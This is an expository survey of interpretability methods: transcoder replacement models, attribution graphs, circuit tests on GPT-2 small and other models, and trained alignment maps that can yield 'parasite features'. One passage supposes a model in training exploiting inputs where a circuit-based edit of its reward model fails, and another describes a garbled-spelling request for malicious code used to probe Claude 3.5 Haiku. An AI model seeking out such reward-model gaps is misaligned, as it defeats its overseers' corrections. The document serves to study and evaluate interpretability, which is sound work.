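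The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. The researchers excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

Other replacement models have matched their original models much more closely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. That figure comes from prompts for the tasks under study, so it does not show that these transcoders are better than Anthropic's. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. In sample images, the replacement model reproduced the composition and style but often changed textures, small objects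 and sharp edges.

### What the error terms do

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add an error term to each transcoder's output, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors the network uses to rescale its activations at their values on that prompt. The local model's activations and output then match the original's exactly.

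This agreement is no evidence that the transcoder is right. Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of a number,

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and the transcoder has learned only the first term. At x = −2 the MLP gives 2 and the transcoder gives 0, so the error term is 2. The local model is therefore ReLU(x) + 2, which is correct at x = −2. If x changes to −3, the MLP gives 3 but the local model still gives 2. The error term supplied the whole answer and cannot respond to the change. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, a local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the input for which someone built it.

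The researchers draw the local model's computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so an explanation that leads back to one stops there.

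When the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph traced 61 per cent of the answer back to the prompt using cross-layer transcoders and 37 per cent using a separate transcoder for each layer. The rest came from error terms.

Unfamiliar prompts can make a replacement model much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a malicious program in a prompt with garbled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The researchers think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. The error terms made this failure visible. A replacement model without them would have continued with the wrong activations.

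### The same outputs by another mechanism

Small error terms do not guarantee that a transcoder works like the MLP. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. With ordinary random data, they learned the right mechanism, with separate features for the positive and negative parts of each number. But when he made a list with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere appear in 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that the original layer does not have, which detects this list and outputs it whole.

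The penalty for active features explains why. The correct mechanism needs three active features for the repeated list, while the memorised version needs only one. A simplified version with three non-negative inputs shows what can go wrong. It has one feature for each input,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

each of which contributes to its own output, and a memorising feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) that contributes to all three.

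| Input | Output of the original | Output of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

If the data consist mostly of inputs like the first two, the substitute looks nearly perfect. It doesn't match the original on the third input, which is an unfamiliar combination. It also doesn't match on the last input, even though that is only a small change from the most familiar one, because all three of the substitute's outputs rise together, while each output in the original depends on one input.

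This suggests comparing the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer, which does not require guessing which unfamiliar inputs will matter. A layer's Jacobian is the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each input. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, though the other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary. A transcoder might learn to imitate the slopes by a trick, and a perfect match may not be desirable, because some slopes in a real network are side effects of neurons that serve several features at once.

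*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied a similar measure to six transcoders for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. In late layers, the transcoders' slopes matched the original MLP's less closely than those of a simpler substitute that keeps only some of the MLP's own neurons. The transcoders' cosine similarity was lower by 0.1 to 0.2. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' match. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders reconstructed outputs better and were easier to read than a selection of strongly active neurons. The two studies used different models and methods, but a substitute can evidently be easier to read and reproduce outputs better without having more accurate slopes.

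Cross-layer transcoders allow another kind of error, because an early feature can contribute directly to a later layer's output. Consider three inputs that are each 0 or 1 and a network that computes

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in layer 1, v = ReLU(u + x₃ − 1) in layer 2.

Here u is 1 if the first two inputs are 1, and v is 1 if all three are. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both with two features in layer 1,

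g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1),

where g contributes to both u and v, and h contributes only to u. This is exact for all eight inputs and never needs more than one active feature, whereas following the original's two steps needs two when all inputs are 1. The penalty therefore favours the version that skips a step.

Setting u to 0 when all inputs are 1 reveals the difference. In the original, v falls to 0, but in the substitute it stays at 1 because g bypasses u. The two also differ on (0, 0, 2), an input outside the usual range, for which the original gives v = 1 and the substitute gives v = 0.

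*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a small logical network whose true computation is known. It also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders can lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. When they do, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

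Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-layer transcoder may skip steps that the original network takes. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original network also does this, the shorter graph is missing part of its computation.

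These examples also weaken an argument in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no circuit of a certain kind in the smallest model, and argues from the 98.7 per cent agreement that poor transcoders were not the reason. Agreement on the next token cannot rule out poor transcoders, because the substitute may reach the same token through a different computation.

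### What perturbation tests show

An attribution graph describes the substitute network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original network.

One graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features work out the approximate size of the sum and others its last digit. Reversing the activation of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. This supports the idea that the model works out the size and the last digit along separate paths. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning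 it should have given 92, so the graph does not predict every answer.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features in the original network. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both order the pairs of features identically. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size.

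The tests are also easier to pass than they seem. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another, so an experiment is almost bound to confirm it. Only the effects on features and outputs later in the chain really test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features together and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect, and they often had to push features well beyond zero to alter the answer.

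A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8. The effects diverged further with each layer, more in size than in direction. Better reconstruction does not ensure a more accurate causal model, since larger transcoders reconstructed the original's activations better but were slightly less faithful under these changes.

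These tests freeze attention even in the original network, so they cannot show whether a change would have made it attend to different tokens. The graphs also leave out how the model chooses which tokens to attend to. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but not how an induction mechanism found the name. In the experiments with computer code, simplifying the head that performed induction caused the largest errors in unfamiliar languages.

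## Circuits in language models, and the inputs on which they fail

A replacement model substitutes new features for a transformer's MLPs. A circuit instead keeps some of the network's own components, such as individual attention heads, and the connections between them. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that these components produce one behaviour and that the rest of the network contributes little to it.

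The best-known example concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how the model does this task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

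### Testing a circuit by patching

To test a circuit, an experimenter runs the network on one prompt but replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a second prompt. This is called patching, or resample ablation. If the components outside the circuit don't matter, the output should match the unpatched network's output on the first prompt. Patching is an interchange intervention on the variables that the simplified model leaves out, and Méloux and colleagues found that a reliable test must intervene on those variables.

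The same procedure works for single connections. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so it has a potential connection to each of them. If the circuit omits the connection from X to Y, the experimenter subtracts X's output on the first prompt from Y's input and adds X's output on the second. X's other connections can stay as they were. Many studies patch only whole components, which makes the test easier to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that a component in the circuit can then use connections the circuit omits.

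Other tests replace the omitted activations with averages or trained constants, and the choice can change the conclusion about a circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the IOI circuit's average lead for the correct name over the wrong one. On a scale where the full network scores 1 and a network with all activations replaced scores 0, the circuit scored 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with activations from other prompts.

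A circuit can also outperform the model it was taken from. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads favoured the correct label more strongly than the intact model did, on both kinds of label tested. Its better performance is an artefact, like that of the simplified bracket network that beat the original on deep nesting. Relying on such scores can also misdirect a search for circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which a search method found two circuits of equal size and the worse one scored higher.

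### What an average hides

Researchers often measure the difference between the network's output and the circuit's by KL divergence. If the network is certain of its answer, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the circuit assigns to that answer. A divergence of 0.1 then corresponds to a probability of about 90 per cent, and a divergence of 10 to about one in 22,000.

Suppose that a circuit has a divergence of 0.1 on 98 prompts and 10 on two. The average is

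(98 · 0.1 + 2 · 10)/100 ≈ 0.3.

A circuit that gives the network's answer a probability of 74 per cent on every prompt always picks the same answer as the network. Another circuit can have the same average but fail completely on two prompts.

### Searching for the worst prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for such failures in the IOI circuit and in the circuits for two other tasks, docstring and greater-than. In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer reads the first line of a Python function, which lists its parameters, and then a description of only some of them. It has to predict the next parameter. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

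For each task they drew 1,000 prompts to run and 1,000 to supply the replacement activations, combined them into a million pairs, and ranked the pairs by KL divergence. The original studies had used pairs whose two prompts were more alike. For IOI, for instance, the two prompts named the same place and object and differed only in the people. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a million pairs matched in this way.

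| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pairing, average | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any pairing, worst pair | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched pairs, average | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairs, 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs, worst pair | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

When any two prompts can form a pair, the median divergence is 5.12, so the IOI circuit does badly on typical pairs as well as rare ones. The researchers defend this harsher test by arguing that the published explanation gives the place and the object no role, so changing them should make no difference. The matched pairs better illustrate how an average can be reassuring even when the circuit fails badly on some inputs, since the worst IOI pair among them lies 15 standard deviations above the mean.

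The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In the worst pair, the network correctly completes "Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany". The circuit answers "them", which would be a sensible ending for the pair's second prompt, where Daniel gives a drink to Samuel and Adam. "Them" is the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst pairs. In the ten worst matched pairs, the circuit always repeats the giver's name.

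In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the replacement activations came from the same prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, although the function it was completing had no such parameter. Some component outside the circuit evidently has a strong influence on the answer, at least for some prompts.

The greater-than circuit matched the network much more closely. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer was the same as the network's. The researchers suggest that these pairs diverge because a year like 1694 leaves only five possible endings, while the second prompt's year, which always ends in 01, leaves 98. This can't be the whole explanation, because the matched pairs also use years ending in 01 and never diverge by more than 0.60. The matched pairs do show that the circuit misses a small part of the network's behaviour. After 1520,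 the network's top endings are the round numbers 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 22 and 23.

It is harder to say what the failures have in common. The researchers suspect that some components outside the IOI circuit become active only when the sentence involves something romantic. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, but the other four mention a basketball. The ten pairs also contain only six different sentences to complete. Across all the pairs, divergences are especially large for kisses and necklaces, but also for some other objects and places. For the docstring circuit, the researchers could not statistically confirm any pattern.

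### Circuits that get right what the network gets wrong

More recent work shows that a circuit's failures can be systematic. Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from those on which it picks the wrong name. Using averages as replacements, they found that four IOI circuits made the same choice as the network on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuits gave the correct answer on most of the network's errors, so they leave out behaviour needed to explain why it makes mistakes.

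Circuits may reproduce errors less well than correct answers because the examples used to find them include few errors. But in a test with science questions, 38 per cent of those examples were errors, and a circuit with 1 per cent of the network's connections still reproduced 80 per cent of the correct answers and only 54 per cent of the wrong ones. Another possible reason is that the network's leading answers have nearly equal scores when it errs, so a small disturbance changes its output. Comparing errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close narrowed the gap in several tasks, but a gap remained for all the IOI circuits.

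Zhang and colleagues then added omitted heads back to the 26-head circuit, each at particular word positions. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the network got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors, and the extended one reproduced 169. Agreement on the correctly answered prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points, or about 106 prompts. This loss offset most of the gain of 137 errors, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. An average over all prompts would therefore hardly reflect the increase in the share of errors reproduced, from a seventh to three quarters.

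### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

If a simplified model works on some inputs and fails on others, one can try to find the boundary. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, do this for causal hypotheses in four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a location in the network that might hold the hypothesised variable.
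3. Swap the activations at this location between all pairs of inputs. Draw a graph in which two inputs are connected if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions, and search for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to this group.

The third step resembles Geiger and colleagues' search for sentences on which every swap worked in BERT, but it allows a few failures. The fourth step adds a way to predict whether the hypothesis will hold for a new input, which their search lacked.

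Li and colleagues first applied the method to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between symbols in the prompt. They deliberately started from a crude hypothesis, that a certain location already holds the final answer, and its IIA was about 78 per cent. The graph showed two groups of inputs, split by whether "A and B" is true. Swaps usually worked within each group but not between them.

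One would expect this if the location holds only C, because if "A and B" is false, C is the final answer, and if "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is. When A, B and C are each true half the time, swapping C gives the answer predicted under the crude hypothesis in 13 of 16 cases, or 81 per cent, which is close to the measured figure. The failed swaps therefore pointed to a missing variable, "A and B". By repeating the procedure, the researchers recovered the rest of the formula and could rule out an equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)".

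In a second case, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is given a list of ten people who each fill a container, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and is asked who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence in the list and uses it to look up the name. Among 512 prompts, swaps worked in both directions for only 24 per cent of the pairs. The hypothesis held mostly for questions about the first three sentences or the last one. Most of the remaining questions were about the six sentences in between.

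When the researchers used this rule to sort new prompts, IIA within the favourable group was 90 per cent. It was 98 per cent when they used a classifier based on the network's internal features. These results are good evidence that the boundary is real. The boundary also limits the hypothesis considerably, because four of ten positions cover 40 per cent of the questions but only 16 per cent of the pairs of questions.

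High agreement within a group can also be nearly worthless as evidence. In a third test, a trained alignment map was meant to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3 per cent. The method found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98 per cent in each. But a swap within either group replaces a language with itself and should leave the answer unchanged, so a location with no influence on the answer would also pass. The groups in the second case are more informative because they contain several positions, and most swaps should change the answer.

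The first step prevents the network's mistakes from counting as failures of the hypothesis, but it also removes the inputs on which the IOI circuits did worst.

### Different simple models for different inputs

When a hypothesis fails on some inputs, another hypothesis may cover them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately in the first four layers, but only the sum in layer 11. In the layers between, no single hypothesis fitted all inputs. A location might behave like X + Y for some inputs and like something else for others.

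Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several models. For example, the combined model could compute X + Y first if X is at most 3, compute Y + Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and add all three numbers in a single step otherwise. The single-step model is trivial, as it is always right about the output because it specifies no intermediate steps. They define a combined model's strength as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. An algorithm assigns inputs to models so that the IIA within each group stays above a chosen level, and assigns any inputs it cannot place to the trivial model.

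The gain from combining models was clearest in a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, which has only 64 possible inputs. If every swap had to succeed, a single non-trivial model covered at most about half the inputs, while two combinations of models covered 75 and 88 per cent of them. When the required IIA was only 80 per cent, single models covered every input, so combining them brought no advantage.

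Combining models gives a more complicated explanation that is easier to fit. In the invented example, the rule for choosing a model fits in one line, but the algorithm returns only lists of inputs. It also uses the same swaps to choose each group and to score it, and the score leaves out swaps between groups. With three equal groups, two thirds of all possible pairs go untested. If every input were in its own group, there would be no swaps between different inputs left to fail. A combined model is therefore more convincing if a simple rule or a classifier can assign new inputs to the right group, as in Li and colleagues' fourth step.

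### Chosen inputs and failure rates

A single prompt on which a circuit fails refutes the claim that it always matches the network, but does not show how often it fails. The circuit's top answer was wrong for eight of the ten worst IOI pairs. Because these were the ten worst of a million, 80 per cent is not an estimate of the circuit's overall failure rate.

Estimating how often a circuit fails requires a random sample of inputs, and the sample must be large if failures are rare. If a circuit fails on 2 per cent of prompts, a random sample of 20 has a 67 per cent chance of containing no failures. It takes 149 prompts to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

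Random samples can also bound the tail of the divergence distribution. The chance that 300 random prompts all fall below the 99th percentile of divergence is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The largest divergence in the sample is therefore an upper bound on the 99th percentile, with 95 per cent confidence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a general formula and calculate that a closer bound needs about 1,050 samples. They also warn that their million unrestricted pairs are not a million independent samples, because the pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts. No sample gives an upper bound on the worst case, because it may not include the worst prompt.

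Stopping a test when the score looks good introduces a different error. Suppose that a circuit agrees with the network on 80 per cent of prompts. A tester tries one prompt and stops if the two agree, reporting 100 per cent. Otherwise the tester tries a second prompt and reports the result for both. The average reported score is

0.8 · 100% + 0.2 · 0.8 · 50% = 88%,

although every prompt was random and the tester reported every result. Longer tests have the same problem in a milder form.

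### Bounds that survive early stopping

The method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lets a tester check the results as often as they like. The tester first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the two models disagree. After every test, the method gives a range for the average score. With 95 per cent confidence, all of these ranges contain the true average, so the tester can stop at any time.

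The simplest version divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the range. After 2,000 tests, the range extends 7 percentage points on either side of the measured average, compared with 3 for a tester who fixed the number of tests in advance.

A more efficient version treats the test as a series of bets. To show that two models disagree on less than 10 per cent of interventions, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a disagreement rate of 10 per cent. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

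1 + λ(z − 0.1),

where z is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing the result. At the largest bet the method allows, λ = −½, an agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and a disagreement by 0.55. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the game is fair, since 0.9 · 1.05 + 0.1 · 0.55 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever having 20 times the original stake is at most one in 20. So if the money reaches 20, the tester can reject the 10 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence.

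With this bet, 62 agreements in a row are enough to pass, and each disagreement cancels the gain from about 12 agreements. One pruned digit classifier with an IIA of 99 per cent passed after 64 tests, whereas the simpler version needed 1,141.

The method also lets testers concentrate on interventions that they expect to fail. Suppose the models disagree half the time on a difficult 10 per cent of interventions and always agree on the rest, so the true disagreement rate is 5 per cent. If 55 per cent of the tests used difficult interventions, the measured rate would be 27.5 per cent. To correct this, testers weight each result by the intended frequency of that kind of intervention divided by its actual frequency in the tests, which is 0.1/0.55 for difficult interventions and 0.9/0.45 for the others. The weighted average is 0.55 · 0.5 · 0.1/0.55, or 5 per cent. A fixed share of the tests must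 still follow the original distribution to keep the weights from becoming too large.

The guarantee holds only if testers draw the inputs independently and at random from the stated distribution, though they may choose the interventions adaptively. They can't test only sentences about kisses and then report a rate for IOI in general. They must also decide how to choose each intervention before seeing its result, and anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs stricter limits. The guarantee covers an average, so a circuit that fails badly on two prompts in a hundred can still pass.

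The results depend heavily on which interventions are included. The pruned digit classifier had an IIA of 99 per cent when each retained neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. At that higher chance, none of the pruned networks could be certified at 90 per cent.

Adaptive choice took more tests than random sampling in Asiaee's main comparison. To show that one simplified network had an IIA below 70 per cent, random sampling took a median of 88 tests, and the better of two adaptive strategies took 118. To certify another at 90 per cent or more, random sampling took 1,217 tests, and the adaptive strategies took 1,708 and 3,800. Each figure comes from only five runs. For now, the main benefit of adaptive choice is that testers can look for failures without invalidating their estimate.

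Asiaee also certified several IOI circuits. The tester runs the model on an altered prompt, restores the circuit's heads to their activations on the original prompt, and measures how much of the lead for the correct name returns. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97 per cent of the lead on average, and 357 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95 per cent. But restoring just three heads recovered 96 per cent. Their restored activations already contain the results of everything earlier heads computed on the original prompt, so the test does not show that three heads alone could solve the task. The statistics are sound, but measuring recovery more precisely would not remove this limitation.

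### What a claim about typical behaviour concedes

Defenders of circuits can reasonably reply that a circuit describes how a network usually performs a task, so failures on a few prompts do not refute it. The 26-head circuit makes the same choice as GPT-2 small on nearly all the prompts that the model answers correctly, at least when averages replace the omitted heads. Researchers can learn from it about the main route by which the correct name reaches the output.

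But the defence excludes more than a few odd sentences. The prompts with the kisses and basketballs follow the task's template and, unlike the deeply nested brackets, have a familiar structure. "Typical" therefore has to mean a stated share of prompts under a stated kind of patching, rather than any ordinary prompt for the task. That share may be very different for prompts that the network gets wrong, so a circuit defended in this way can't be assumed to explain the network's errors.

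An average over typical inputs also offers little protection when something searches for exceptions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, a network that scores another model's behaviour during training. Suppose that engineers use a circuit to edit the reward model so that it better reflects human values. The model in training is rewarded for finding whatever scores well, including cases in which the edit does not work. Those cases can then become common, even if they were rare when the engineers tested the circuit. Ruling them out would take a proof that covers all inputs.

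## A carry variable that passes the intervention test without being used

Most circuit tests swap whole attention heads, but a variable may not have a head to itself, and networks often spread one variable over many neurons. To find such a variable, researchers train the alignment map. Unlike the fixed map in Asiaee's pruning, a trained map can make a variable pass the intervention test even if the network does not use it.

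### Distributed alignment search

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c by way of two neurons,

h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, where S = a + b.

The next layer recovers S as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and c as (h₁ − h₂)/2, then adds them. On the base (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 0. On the source (4, 5, 6), they are 15 and 3. Replacing the base's S with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. But swapping h₁ gives 15, swapping h₂ gives 6, and swapping both gives 15, so neither the individual neurons nor the pair plays the role of S.

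Rotating the axes by 45 degrees solves the problem. The new coordinates are (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which depends only on S, and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which depends only on c. If we swap the coordinate for S and rotate back, the neurons become 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds such a rotation by training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher first chooses a simplified model, a location in the network, and the number of rotated coordinates that will stand for the variable. The method then runs many swaps and adjusts the rotation in small steps until the network's outputs match the simplified model's predictions, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The rotation's score is its IIA on pairs of inputs kept out of the training.

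With a single coordinate, the rotation amounts to a direction v of length 1, and a swap changes the activations to

base + (v · source − v · base) v,

where v · source is how far the source's activations extend along v. Training depends only on the output after the swap. Nothing in it checks whether the network itself uses v to pass on the variable.

### Joining two unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how a trained map can exploit this. Activations differ along a discriminative direction according to some property of the input. Pushing them along a steering direction changes the output in a particular way. If the two directions have no causal connection in the network's normal operation, a map that reads the property from the discriminative direction and writes it into the steering direction creates what they call a parasite feature.

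Consider a network that adds two-digit numbers correctly, and two directions d and s in one of its layers. The value of d is 1 if the last digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but later layers ignore it. The value of s is 0 on every ordinary input. If someone pushes s above 2, the network's answer rises by 10, and if someone pushes it below −2, the answer falls by 10. A linear map can define two new coordinates,

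V = d and U = s − 3d,

from which we recover the old ones as d = V and s = U + 3V. Now V looks like a carry variable. The table shows what happens when the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none.

| Swapped from source into base | V | U | s = U + 3V | Answer | Answer if V held the carry and U did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −3 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
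| V | −1 | −3 | −6 | 81 | 81 |
| U | 1 | 3 | 6 | 101 | 91 |
| V and U | −1 | 3 | 0 | 91 | 81 |

Swapping V removes the carry, as the hypothesis predicts. The swap works only because the definition of U ties s to d, so replacing V while holding U fixed also changes s. d never influences s in the network itself. The usual test swaps only V, so it would miss the two failures in the lower rows.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions. First, one direction must separate the two classes of input without overlap. Second, pushing far enough along another direction must produce one kind of answer, and pushing far enough the opposite way must produce the other. Third, the two directions must not be parallel, and the classes must be compact and far apart compared with the push required.

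The last condition ensures that one amplification factor works for all pairs. In the example the factor is 3, and it has to lie between two limits:

(largest s + threshold) / (smallest gap between the classes) < factor < (smallest distance from s to the threshold) / (spread within a class).

If the factor is below the lower limit, some swaps between classes fail to change the answer, and if it is above the upper limit, some swaps within a class wrongly change it. If d varies between 0.9 and 1.1 with a carry and between −1.1 and −0.9 without one, the factor can be anything between about 1.1 and 10. The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, although the theorem doesn't list this condition. Swapping an input with itself leaves the network's answer unchanged, so no map could correct a wrong one.

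A rotation has less freedom because it reads and writes along the same direction and cannot amplify. In the example, a rotation using the direction halfway between d and s would move s by only 1, half the difference in d, which is too little to reach the threshold. If the classes lay at 3 and −3 instead, the same rotation would move s by 3 and the swap would succeed. A second theorem in the paper gives the stricter conditions under which rotations can also find parasite features.

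### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

The main experiment tests Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that answers 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions correctly. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, sets a carry variable to true if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and increases the tens by one if the carry is true. This algorithm comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tests for interpretability methods, where attempts to locate the carry using rotations had failed. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which is false, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

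Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations at the last token of the prompt, then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces the first of the two resulting coordinates. They trained the map on 34,400 pairs of additions and tested it on 1,000 others. It controlled the tens digit far better than a rotation did, and worked best in layer 20. By the usual standard, this result would count as finding the carry variable.

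To interpret the map, they moved test prompts to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Additions with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal. Along the other diagonal, the answer rose or fell by 10, except in a middle region where it stayed the same. Both clusters lay in that region.

That layout matches the invented network. It also implies that moving a prompt from one cluster to the other, which swaps both coordinates, would not change the answer, even though the plane supposedly contains the carry. The researchers emphasise that the two diagonals are at right angles, but this is weaker evidence than the position of the clusters, because a linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles.

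They then removed the plane from the activations altogether. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, against 99.1 per cent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 per cent after removing a random plane, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. Removing the carry plane may therefore have done slightly more damage than removing a random one, but it did far less than losing the carry should do. A model that always left out the carry would get about 45 per cent of random additions wrong.

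A variant of the experiment undermines the original result even more. The researchers trained the map so that the same difference between carry and no carry would change the answer by a number n from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. With n = 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible method of addition has such a variable, yet the swaps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every n. Success with 10 is therefore hardly evidence for a carry variable, because the map would probably have succeeded whether or not the model had one there.

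These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that the model could represent one non-linearly, in which case neither a rotation nor their map would find it. They show only that this particular plane passes the intervention test without being used.

### Making gender control the verb

They also tested a hypothesis that is certainly wrong about English, using Pythia-1b, which handles ordinary agreement in number and gender well. The hypothesis predicts a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". All the subjects are singular, so a competent model uses "is" for both.

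A sentence can continue in many ways, so the researchers measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended kind of verb over the other. On held-out sentences, swaps made with the more flexible map had a strong effect on the verb, and swaps made with a rotation had a weaker one. The effect was greatest in layer 4, and the map of outputs for that layer had the same layout as the one for the carry. Gender separated the prompts along one diagonal, and the verb changed along the other.

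For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, as in "The key next to the counter is" and "The keys next to the counter are". This time the singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and one direction could both separate the prompts and steer the verb. This control shows that the unusual layout is not simply a product of the flexible map, though it would be more convincing with several genuine variables instead of one.

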